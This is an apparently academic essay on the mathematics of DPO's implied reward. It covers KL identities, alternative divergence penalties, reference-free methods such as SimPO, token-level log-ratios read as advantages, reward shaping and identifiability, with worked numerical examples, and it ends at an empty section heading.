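DPO software commonly records the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers during training. A developer might expect the curve for preferred answers to rise and the other to fall. Often both fall, and part of the explanation is a simple identity. Averaged over answers drawn from the reference policy, the implied reward is

E_ref[β log(π/π_ref)] = β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

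= −β Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log(π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x))

= −β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The logarithm makes this average negative whenever the two policies differ. If a policy moves from 50/50 between two answers to 75/25, one log-ratio rises to 0.41 but the other falls to −0.69. In the example with three answers, the average is 0.5 × (−1.03) + 0.3 × (−0.03) + 0.2 × 0.97 ≈ −0.33.

Averaging over the trained policy's own answers reverses the sign:

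E_π[β log(π/π_ref)] = β Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the example this is about 0.32. The same policy can therefore have a negative or a positive average implied reward, depending on which model wrote the answers. A positive average on the policy's own answers is not evidence of quality, because it measures how far the policy has moved from its reference, regardless of direction. If the rewards of A and C were swapped, so that training favoured the worst answer, the average would still be positive, at 0.19.

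Preference datasets often consist of answers from the reference model or a similar one, so the first identity applies at least roughly to the logs. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used it in 2024 to explain a pattern that practitioners had already noticed. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the Reddit summaries. When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, the implied rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell, while the gap between them widened. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the average implied reward showed no clear trend, and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero. The identity also holds in this second run, but it concerns text that the untuned model would write, unlike the summaries in the dataset.

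The identity fixes only the average over preferred and rejected answers together, so preferred answers could still rise on average if rejected ones fell far enough. But the worked example shows that preferred answers can also fall on average, even at the exact optimum. Suppose annotators see two answers drawn independently from the reference, choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model, and toss a coin when the two are identical. At the optimum, the average implied reward is −0.08 for preferred answers and −0.58 for rejected ones. C's probability has more than doubled, but A is so common under the reference that it still makes up 35% of the preferred answers, and its negative log-ratio brings their average below zero.

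The implied reward of preferred answers is even more likely to fall when developers first fine-tune the reference on those answers alone, as they often do. If the fine-tuned model reproduces the distribution of preferred answers well, those answers are in effect samples from the reference, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues conclude that the answers' average implied reward must go down. Fine-tuning only approximates the distribution, so the argument shows that the reward tends to fall, but not by how much. It also doesn't show whether the loss of probability harms the model.

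### Where the logarithm comes from

The implied reward is a logarithm because the penalty in the original objective is a KL divergence. Wang and colleagues work out what happens with other penalties from the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL(π ‖ π_ref), the penalty in RLHF and DPO, which the literature calls reverse KL. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives KL(π_ref ‖ π), or forward KL, the same quantity that determines the average implied reward on the reference's answers.

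To find the optimal policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so the gain in reward minus the increase in penalty must be the same for every answer:

r(x,y) − β f′(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = constant for the prompt

Here f′ is the derivative of f. Solving for the reward gives β f′(π/π_ref) plus a constant. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, just as β log Z(x) does. For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, so the reward is DPO's β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. The table shows four versions of the formula applied to the policy and original reference from the worked example, with β = 1, u = π/π_ref, and constants omitted.

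| Penalty | Formula | A | B | C | Predicted choice of C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 | 73% |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −2.79 | −1.03 | −0.38 | 66% |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2u/(1+u)) | −0.64 | −0.01 | 0.37 | 60% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2(1 − 1/√u) | −1.34 | −0.03 | 0.77 | 69% |

All four formulas increase with u, so they rank the answers to a prompt in the same order. The gaps between the rewards differ, so the formulas predict preferences of different strengths. Someone who has only the two models and doesn't know which penalty the training objective used can recover the order of the answers but not the size of the gaps.

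The method doesn't extend to every f-divergence. Wang and colleagues require f′ to be invertible and undefined at u = 0. The three alternatives in the table satisfy this because their f′ falls towards minus infinity as u approaches zero, so no finite reward can make it optimal to give an answer a probability of exactly zero. The chi-squared divergence has f′(u) = 2(u − 1), which is −2 at zero. A sufficiently bad answer can therefore reach zero probability, and the policy then no longer shows how bad the answer was. Total variation distance fails because its f′ takes only two values, so it can't be inverted. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list a later method that uses chi-squared as a stronger restraint against over-optimisation. Adding a KL term to a chi-squared penalty would satisfy the condition, because the logarithm again rules out a probability of zero.

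Researchers try other penalties mainly to get more varied output, because reverse KL tends to concentrate probability on a few kinds of answer. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on conversations annotated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured an alignment accuracy of 67.2% with reverse KL, 66.8% with Jensen–Shannon and 54.3% with forward KL. Diversity ranked in the opposite order, with forward KL producing the most varied text. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep reverse KL when accuracy matters most. The results are weaker evidence that the logarithm gives the right distances between answers, because each penalty produced a different policy and the comparison covers one small model.

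### Rewards without a reference

Some methods leave the reference out altogether. The best known is SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, which defines the reward as

r(x,y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. This is β times the average log-probability per token. Its loss also requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ. Leaving out the reference saves memory and computation, but Meng and colleagues also object to the log-ratio itself. A language model generates text from its own probabilities, and the reference plays no part at that stage. A DPO policy can give the preferred answer a higher implied reward and still be less likely to produce it. In their experiments, DPO-trained models gave the preferred answer a higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

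This can happen even when DPO works as intended. With the original reference of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), suppose the rewards are 0, 0.3 and 0.6 instead of 0, 1 and 2. The optimal policy at β = 1 is then (0.39, 0.32, 0.29). The worst answer is still the most likely, because the reference gave it the highest probability and the differences in reward are too small to overcome that. The policy's probabilities therefore rank the answers in reverse order of reward, even though the log-ratios rank them correctly.

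A derivation like DPO's is available without a reference. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, weighted by α. The optimal policy is then

π(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/α)/Z(x)

so the reward is α log π(y|x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For a finite set of answers, this is the same as using KL with a reference that gives every answer equal probability. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and α = 1, the optimal policy is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67), and its log-probabilities are again exactly 1 apart.

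One still can't drop the reference from a policy that DPO has already trained, because that is another way of changing the reference. In the worked example, the DPO policy's log-probabilities are −1.72, −1.23 and −0.64. They happen to be in the right order, but the gaps between them are 0.49 and 0.59, whereas the gaps in the reward were 1.

Çağatan and Akgün stress that SimPO's length normalisation and margin are practical additions that do not follow from the entropy objective. Without the normalisation, a long answer has a low log-probability just because it has many tokens, and Meng and colleagues found that training then produced longer but worse text. Dividing by length still leaves a reward that assigns a number to every prompt and completion, but SimPO's policy is not in general optimal for that reward. Under the entropy objective with a fixed α, the optimal policy for the reward (α/|y|)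 log π(y|x) is proportional to π(y|x) raised to the power 1/|y|, which is generally not π.

SimPO nevertheless trains good policies. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After a correction for answer length, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 44.7% of these comparisons when trained with SimPO and 40.3% when trained with DPO. Like the original DPO experiments, this benchmark evaluates the text a policy generates, not the accuracy of its reward.

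The reference seems to matter more when a policy trains on new answers it generates itself. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using an explicit reward model and either an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. The entropy runs often over-optimised, meaning the reward model's scores went up while the summaries got worse. With the 2.8B model, every entropy run ended no better than the SFT model, even at low learning rates, while the KL runs stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. They suggest that SimPO succeeds because a fixed dataset and a target margin partly substitute for the reference used in DPO.

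## What does the log-ratio measure at a single token?

Preferences between whole answers don't determine how the implied reward is divided among the tokens, but DPO assigns each token β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). If the policy is optimal, this quantity equals the token's reward plus the change in value from the state before the token to the state after it. That makes it an advantage, and researchers disagree about whether an advantage should count as a reward.

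### From answers to tokens

Let V(s) be the soft value of a text s, the best score on the KL-regularised objective that any policy can achieve from s onwards. A finished answer has a value of zero because nothing follows it. Adding token a to s always produces the same longer text s′, so the total from a onwards, before any penalty for choosing a itself, is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

At s, the best policy chooses the next token so as to maximise

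E[Q(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))]

The original derivation of DPO solved this problem for whole answers. Here a token takes the place of the answer and Q takes the place of the reward, so the solution has the same form:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

As before, the best achievable score is β log Z(s), which is therefore equal to V(s). Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

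Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use this identity to connect DPO with the token-level MDP. The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage of token a. Even if a token has no reward of its own, its log-ratio is positive when adding it raises the value of the text and negative when adding it lowers that value.

Over a whole answer the values cancel, because the V(s′) of one step is the V(s) of the next. Only the value of the prompt remains:

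Σ_t β log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = r(x,y) − V(x)

Since V(x) is β log Z(x), this matches the earlier result for whole answers. The identity holds exactly only if the policy is optimal for r.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose every answer consists of two tokens, a or b followed by c or d. The reference policy gives each option a probability of one half, β is 1, and the only reward comes at the end: 0 for "ac", 2 for "ad", and 1 for both "bc" and "bd". Working backwards from the end gives

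V(a) = log(½e⁰ + ½e²) ≈ 1.434

V(b) = log(½e¹ + ½e¹) = 1

V(start) = log(½e^1.434 + ½e¹) ≈ 1.240

The optimal policy chooses a first about 61% of the time. After a, it chooses d 88% of the time. After b, it matches the reference policy. The log-ratios are as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Log-ratio of first token | Log-ratio of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 |
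| ad | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 |
| bc | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |
| bd | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 |

Each total is the reward minus 1.240. The first token always has a true reward of zero, but its log-ratio is positive for a and negative for b, because a makes "ad" possible. The second token after b completes an answer with a reward of 1, but its log-ratio is zero because the reward is the same whether the token is c or d.

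Unlike log-ratios, action-values count the final reward more than once when added up over an answer. For "ad", the action-values are 1.434 for a and 2 for d, which add up to 3.434 although the return is only 2. The log-ratio avoids this double counting by subtracting the value already reached at each step, so its total differs from the return by the same amount for every answer.

A token's log-ratio also depends on the reference policy's probabilities for later tokens. If the reference follows a with c 90% of the time instead of half the time, and everything else stays the same, V(a) falls to 0.494 and V(start) to 0.779, so the log-ratio of a becomes −0.285 and that of b becomes +0.221. The answer with the highest reward still begins with a, but steering the policy towards d now incurs a larger KL penalty. A developer who picked the token with the highest log-ratio at each step would choose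 b and miss that answer.

Changing β has a similar effect. With the original reference, the true rewards of a and b remain zero throughout, but their scores change:

| β | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.194 | −0.240 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | −0.861 |

As β approaches zero, the scores approach 0 and −1, which are the advantages in ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty. Choosing b then means giving up a reward of 2 for a reward of 1. At β = 10, the penalty for departing from the reference is so large that the policy can shift only slightly toward the better option, and the two tokens have almost the same score.

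### Which advantage?

The literature uses two definitions of Q in this setting, which can make the identity look inconsistent. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues put part of the KL penalty into the action-value:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

With this definition, subtracting V(s) gives β log π*(a|s), with no reference policy in the denominator. Yet the same paper calls the log-ratio "precisely the optimal advantage function", and *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) repeats the phrase. The log-ratio is the advantage only if one treats the entire KL term as a separate penalty, as in the derivation above. If β log π_ref is part of the reward, the advantage is β log π.

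Both definitions give the same V(s), since they differ only in where they count the β log π_ref term. In the example, the advantages of a and b are 0.194 and −0.240 with a separate penalty, and −0.499 and −0.933 with β log π_ref in the reward. The gap between a and b is the same in both cases because the reference gives them equal probability, which it usually doesn't do for tokens in real text. Suppose training lowers the probability of a common word from 40% to 38% and raises that of a rare word from 0.1% to 1%. With β = 1, the common word has a log-probability of −0.97 and the rare one −4.6, but their log-ratios are −0.05 and 2.3. Ranking tokens by β log π would mostly show which words are common, so the separate penalty is the more useful convention for DPO, and "advantage" here means the advantage under that convention.

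Even so, the log-ratio differs from the optimal advantage in most reinforcement-learning textbooks. Without a KL penalty, the best action in a state has an advantage of zero and every worse action has a negative one. The log-ratio of a in the example is positive because V(start) includes the penalty for the policy's first choice and Q(start,a) does not. As with whole answers, the log-ratio's average over the policy's own choices is β times the KL divergence, or 0.023 for the first token in the example.

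### Why the optimal policy stays the same

The identity has the form of potential-based shaping, with V as the potential Φ. Shaping adds small rewards for progress to help agents that rarely receive a reward, but these additions can accidentally change the task. If an agent in a maze receives +1 each time it steps onto the square next to the exit, it can earn more by stepping on and off that square than by leaving. Potential-based shaping prevents this because the agent loses the bonus when it steps off.

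In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition to the reward may change which policy is optimal, unless it only rescales the reward by a positive factor. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that are not potential-based.

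Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain that the optimum is unchanged because potentials cancel along a path. Finished answers have a value of zero, so only the prompt's value remains, and the policy doesn't choose the prompt. The optimum also stays the same with a KL penalty, because shaping adds the same amount to every answer's return and doesn't change the penalty. In the two-token example, that amount is −1.240.

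Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) argue in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, V is the best possible potential for credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions caused a result. After shaping with V, an optimal action has an expected reward of zero and any other action has a negative one, so an agent can recognise a mistake without waiting for its consequences. Without this shaping, a model that receives one score for a 200-token answer would have to learn over many attempts which tokens mattered.

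But calculating V requires solving the task first. Zou and colleagues avoid this by estimating V from a collection of similar tasks. DPO doesn't calculate V either, but if its policy is close to optimal, the log-ratios contain the differences in V.

### Is an advantage a reward?

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, do treat the log-ratio as a reward. They begin with behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. The cloned policy often fails in situations the expert never demonstrated, so they compute β times its log-ratio to a prior policy, freeze the result, and use it as the reward for further reinforcement learning. They call this reward "coherent" because the cloned policy is optimal for it. An advantage works as their reward because it is a shaped version of the expert's reward and gives the agent feedback at every step.

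Their method also requires the policy to equal the prior wherever it has no data, so that unfamiliar states have a reward of zero, and they design the network to achieve this. DPO has no comparable safeguard, so a nonzero log-ratio on unusual text may be a side effect of training rather than an estimate of anything. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) applies the coherent reward to fine-tuning large pretrained control policies and describes it as encouraging the agent to return to demonstrated behaviour.

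Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, regard the same practice as a misunderstanding, though often a harmless one. They question the usual assumption that people compare two pieces of behaviour by their partial return, the sum of the rewards within each piece. Suppose one clip shows an agent in a maze taking two steps towards the exit and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so under this assumption people would choose each clip half the time. Most people would presumably prefer the agent heading for the exit.

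The regret model predicts this preference. Regret is how much worse a piece of behaviour is than optimal behaviour from the same starting point. For the clip that moves towards the exit it is zero. The other clip has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Regret is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed, so the probability of preferring the piece σ₁ to σ₂ is

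P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = σ(Σ_σ₁ A*(s,a) − Σ_σ₂ A*(s,a))

where σ without a subscript is the logistic function and each sum runs over the steps of one piece. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier paper by Knox and some of the same co-authors, reports that this model predicts real human preferences better than partial return does. If so, a network trained on such preferences learns advantages, even when its developers call its output a reward.

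For ordinary DPO data, however, the two models make the same predictions. Knox and colleagues note that this happens when both pieces of behaviour start in the same state, run to the end, and involve no chance events, as two complete answers to one prompt do. We therefore can't tell which model is right from the whole-answer preferences that DPO learns from, and DPO's loss is the same under either. The models differ when annotators see unfinished text, which could happen in practice if a length limit cuts answers off. If annotators compared only the first tokens a and b from the example, partial return would predict an even split, since neither token has a reward yet. With the log-ratios as advantages, the regret model would predict that they choose a 61% of the time.

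Knox and colleagues also examine what happens when developers treat an advantage as a reward. If the advantages are exact, the optimal policies stay the same, and the remaining objection is that the training is unnecessary. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that knows the advantages can already choose the action with the highest one. Similarly, a DPO model would gain nothing from further training on its own log-ratios with the same reference and β, because it is already optimal for them, though a different model might still benefit.

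Errors in the learned scores can do more harm. If an algorithm learns by comparing segments of equal length, adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change its predictions, so the learned scores may all be too high or too low. An agent that maximises their sum might then avoid finishing a task, because each extra step adds to the total, or finish too early. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared training on the learned advantages as a reward with choosing the action that has the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict the better method from whether the optimal policy ends the task and whether the agent could gain reward by looping.

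A language model can't exploit a loop, because a text never returns to an earlier state. But a constant added to every token's reward could still favour long or short answers. DPO rules out a free constant of this kind, as it does for whole answers, because the next-token probabilities must add up to one. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about its own method, which replaces the advantage in the regret model with β log π and trains the policy directly. The paper shows that DPO is the special case in which the two pieces of behaviour being compared are single actions taken from the same state.

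Hejna and colleagues tested their method on six simulated robot tasks, using artificial preferences generated from an expert's estimated advantages. It generally matched or beat a method that first learned a reward, and in the image-based version it needed about a quarter as many parameters. Because the artificial preferences followed the regret model by design, these results don't show that human preferences follow it. In a smaller test with 100 or 500 human preferences, the method scored 48 against the reward-learning baseline's 72 on a simulated walking task, but 109 against 89 on a hopping task. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences followed a single annotator's prepared rules rather than regret.

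Part of this dispute is about terminology. In reinforcement learning, a reward is specified before the task is solved, while an advantage measures what an action is worth given the solution. DPO's token scores are derived as advantages, but they are also a valid reward function, because they assign a number to every state and action, add up to the right totals, and have the same optimal policy as the original reward. However, they don't show which tokens originally received the reward. If the policy is close to optimal, a developer can conclude from a token's low log-ratio that the token made good answers harder to reach, but not that anyone would have penalized it in isolation.

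### When the environment also adds text

All of this assumes that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. Sampling tokens at random doesn't violate the assumption, because the policy makes the random choice and the chosen token is then added to the text. In a conversation or a task with tools, however, some of the text comes from the user or the tools. A user can reply differently to the same question, and the same search can return different pages on different days.

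The derivation of Watson and colleagues covers this case. Without discounting, it gives

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The log-ratio now depends on the average value of the possible next states, while the episode continues from only one of them. The values no longer cancel completely over an episode:

Σ_t β log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) = return − V(x) − luck

Here luck is the sum of V(s′) − E[V(s′)] over the steps, or how much better the environment's responses turned out than the average.

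Suppose the environment chooses the second token in the earlier example, with equal chances for c and d. After a, the return is 0 or 2, with an average of 1. After b, it is always 1. Neither first token is better on average, so the optimal policy equals the reference and both tokens have a log-ratio of zero. If annotators judge returns according to the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer "ad" to "ac" 88% of the time. The log-ratios give a probability of 50%, because the policy chose a in both cases.

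Whether that prediction is wrong depends on what annotators judge. Under the regret model, they judge the decisions and ignore luck, so 50% is correct. Knox and colleagues correct for random transitions in their definition of regret for this reason. But an annotator who reads two records of an agent at work may not know how much was luck. If a sensible search fails because a website is down, the annotator may well reject the whole record.

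If annotators do judge outcomes, DPO can learn the wrong policy. Suppose *a* leads to a return of 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, while *b* still gives 1. The average returns are equal, but annotators prefer the result of *a* to that of *b* only about 44% of the time, because the Bradley–Terry model limits how much one large success can count. If the loss includes only the tokens that the policy chose, the best fit makes the log-ratio for *a* 0.24 lower than for *b*, and the policy chooses *a* 44% of the time instead of half the time.

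Including the environment's tokens in the loss causes the opposite problem. In the example with returns of 0, 2 and 1, DPO would treat c and d as the model's choices and learn the policy from the original table. That policy gives d an 88% probability after a, although the environment still produces it only half the time. The policy therefore chooses a over b 61% of the time. It would still favor a if b's return were 1.3, even though a's average return is only 1.

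These difficulties don't affect the most common use of DPO in conversations, which compares two replies to the same history. No user speaks in the middle of a reply, so the identity holds within it. The difficulties can affect comparisons of whole conversations or complete agent runs. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest both as extensions of DPO and say that training on full records could teach an agent to explore well. However, they prove the one-to-one match between rewards and action-values for settings where transitions are deterministic and no state recurs. Applying the result to websites and human users requires a further argument about randomness.

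Knox and colleagues point out that RLHF for chat models usually optimises each reply as if nothing came after it. This would be shortsighted if a reply's score were an ordinary reward, because the score would leave out the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. A clarifying question, for example, may be less useful in itself than an immediate answer but lead to a better answer later. If annotators take this into account and prefer the question, the score is an advantage, and choosing the reply with the highest score is already the right policy for the whole conversation. Knox and colleagues discuss this for ChatGPT and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, so the output of an explicit reward model may also be an advantage, even though it is called a reward.

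Hejna and colleagues designed their method for multi-step tasks, including those that involve chance. They proposed multi-turn dialogue as an application, but in 2023 they knew of no multi-turn preference dataset for language models. Later work has continued in other areas of control. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), for instance, uses the regret model and Hejna and colleagues' loss to learn policies from recorded behaviour. In such work, the choice of preference model matters in practice because two recorded pieces of behaviour may start in different states, stop before the task is over, or include chance events.

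### Do the log-ratios find the right tokens?

The identity describes an exact optimum. A real DPO model may not assign credit to the right tokens, since its training data contain only judgments of whole answers, so this has to be tested. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues examined it with Pythia 2.8B trained on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary, inserted errors, and coloured each token by its log-ratio.

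In one example, a job applicant had named a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars, received an offer of 38,000, and wondered whether to negotiate. The altered summary gave the offer as 250,000 and described the entry-level job as a management position. The colouring highlighted both errors, while the other tokens had similar scores in the two versions. In two other examples, from posts about running and video cameras, it highlighted an invented knee injury and a reference to an iPhone. In all three examples, the sum of the log-ratios also ranked the correct summary higher.

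The salary example shows the pattern we would expect from advantages. The wrong salary lowers the summary's value, and the identity compares each later token with this lower value. So accurate words after the error should have ordinary scores, and a second error should again score low. A method that divided the blame evenly would have lowered the score of every token in the summary.

But three selected examples are weak evidence, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call their observations qualitative and ask for a larger study. The inserted errors are also easy cases, because each contradicts the post in a few specific words. An answer with a flawed argument or an unhelpful structure may not go wrong at any single token. One could test this directly by having the policy complete a text many times with and without a given token, scoring the completions with an independent reward model, and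 comparing the difference in average scores with the log-ratios.

Knox and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial preferences between short pieces of behaviour in each of 100 small environments, and learned advantages from them. When they used these advantages as rewards, a standard algorithm learned faster than it did with the true reward, though not as fast as with exact advantages. Preferences between multi-step pieces can therefore contain enough information to assign useful credit to single steps. These environments are much simpler than text generation, and the algorithm encounters the same states repeatedly, while a language model has to assign credit in texts it has never seen.

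*2D-DPO* provides indirect evidence on this question. Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4 score each sentence of an answer for qualities such as correctness and clarity, then used the scores to weight the log-ratios of that sentence's tokens. If plain DPO assigned credit badly, this weighting should help considerably. The gains were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 27.0% of comparisons with the sentence scores and 25.9% with plain DPO, a difference smaller than the benchmark's margin of error of about two points. On AlpacaEval 2, it won 32.1% and 31.7% after correcting for length. Qwen2 7B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, rising from 29.1% to 31.5%. These results are hard to interpret because GPT-4's scores also add information about quality that was not in the original preferences, and a small gain could mean that the scores were poor.

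Explicit reward models can also produce token scores. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run an ordinary reward model on every unfinished version of an answer and give each token the resulting change in score:

r(s,a) = R(x, text up to and including a) − R(x, text before a)

In the token-level MDP the previous text is the state, so this reward can depend on that text without violating the Markov property, although they say it does violate it. The reward is a form of potential-based shaping, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In their experiments it consistently improved on PPO with a single reward at the end of the response.

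*RED* and DPO can therefore give every answer the same total, up to a constant for the prompt, and still assign different scores to the same token. The potential in *RED* is the reward model's score for an unfinished text, although developers usually train reward models only on finished ones. In DPO the potential is the soft value, which depends on how the answer could continue. In the two-token example, a reward model might give the lone token *a* any score without affecting its ranking of complete answers, but the log-ratio of *a* must be 0.194 once the policy is optimal. Developers who derive process rewards, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, from log-ratios rely on the optimal policy determining the log-ratio at each token.

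## If every policy implies a reward, what does DPO's reward say about the preferences?

A token's log-ratio is an advantage only for a reward under which the policy is optimal. Such a reward always exists, because any policy that gives every answer a positive probability is optimal for its own implied reward. Even a model that was never trained on human preferences has one. If DPO's implied reward contains any information about what people prefer, that must be because of how DPO fits it.

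### Any policy will do

The proof takes one line. Put the implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), into the formula for the optimal policy:

π_ref(y|x) · exp(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) / Z(x) = π(y|x) / Z(x)

The probabilities in π add up to one, so Z(x) is 1 and the result is π itself, however π was produced.

The earlier example has three answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1. If a software fault scrambled the model's weights and left it with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the implied rewards would be 0.18, −1.10 and 0.41, and the scrambled policy would be exactly optimal for them.

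A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that, at the token level, one can always read the logits as the optimal action-values for some reward under the KL-regularised objective. This applies to any language model, even one with no preference training, though they caution that the reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. For them, the question is how to fine-tune the model so that this reward agrees with human preferences.

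In fact, a policy is optimal for many token-level rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out the whole set for policies trained with an entropy bonus. With a KL penalty and no discounting, their formula becomes

r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + v(s) − v(s′)

where v can be any function of the text that is zero for finished answers. Each choice of v gives one reward for which π is optimal and v is the soft value. Cao and colleagues explain the freedom by counting. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a reward function has 50,000 numbers for each text, but the policy supplies only 49,999 independent probabilities, because they must add up to one. The missing number is v(s).

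The implied reward is the member of this set with v = 0 everywhere. Under it, no text is worth more than any other, so a policy can be optimal by considering one token at a time. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent.

More evidence can sometimes show which reward explains a policy. Someone who takes an unpaid internship may enjoy the work or may expect it to lead to a good job. Watching a second person with the same tastes but less concern for the future would help show which. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant if their discount rates or environments differ enough, but DPO yields only one policy, with no discounting. A single environment with a fixed time limit can also be enough if the reward stays the same over time, but every state must then be reachable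 in the same number of steps. Text generation doesn't meet this condition, because a five-token text can't be reached in three steps.

### A reward that moves with the policy

In the maze, the reward exists first and the policy gradually improves at collecting it. In DPO, the policy defines the reward, so the implied reward changes with each update and the current policy is always optimal for it.

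DPO also doesn't maximise this reward. On a pair where annotators choose the better answer 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the two implied rewards differ by 1. If the difference is 2, and the model therefore predicts 88%, further training on representative data reduces it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe DPO as adjusting a reward from which the policy follows automatically. Since DPO doesn't train the policy to maximise reward, they make no claim about whether the implied values should rise during training.

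A developer could try to maximise the implied reward over the policy that defines it, but the result would be useless. Under the KL-regularised objective, the score would be

E_π[β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0

for every policy, so there would be nothing to improve. Without the penalty, the average implied reward is β times the KL divergence, and maximising it only pushes the policy away from the reference. In the example with three answers, the maximum is log 5 ≈ 1.61, which the policy reaches by always choosing C. It would choose C even if C were the worst answer, because C is the one the reference considers least likely.

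### What the preference data add

The triviality objection shows only that having an implied reward is no achievement, not that the reward contains no information about the preferences. An explicit reward model with random weights also gives every answer a score, and nobody takes those scores as evidence about human preferences. In both cases, that information comes from fitting the scores to recorded choices, with a loss of the same form.

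The original rewards in the example were 0, 1 and 2, so annotators choose B over A 73% of the time. The scrambled policy's implied rewards predict 22%, while those of DPO's target policy predict the same 73%. Each policy is optimal for its own implied rewards, but only the target policy's implied rewards match the annotators' choices.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how precisely unlimited data of different kinds would determine a reward. An optimal policy under an entropy bonus determines the reward up to potential-based shaping and, in environments with chance events, up to a redistribution of reward among the possible next states. Comparisons of complete episodes, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, also determine the reward up to shaping, but the shaping potential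 must have the same value in every starting state.

That last restriction comes from comparing episodes with different starting points. DPO's data contain only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so they determine the reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt. The optimal policy determines the reward up to the same constants, so under ideal conditions, turning the comparisons into a policy loses no information about the reward.

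Five conditions are enough for this to work. Annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover every answer, the data are unlimited, the policy can represent any set of probabilities, and training reaches the minimum of the loss. If annotators prefer the first answer in a pair with probability p and the model predicts q, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

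which is lowest at q = p. Under the first condition some reward reproduces every p, and under the fourth some policy has that reward as its implied reward, up to a constant for each prompt. All pairs can therefore reach their minimum together. The gaps between implied rewards then equal the gaps between true rewards. Annotators needn't compare every pair, because comparisons of A with B and of B with C also determine the gap between A and C.

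### Choices that do not fit Bradley–Terry

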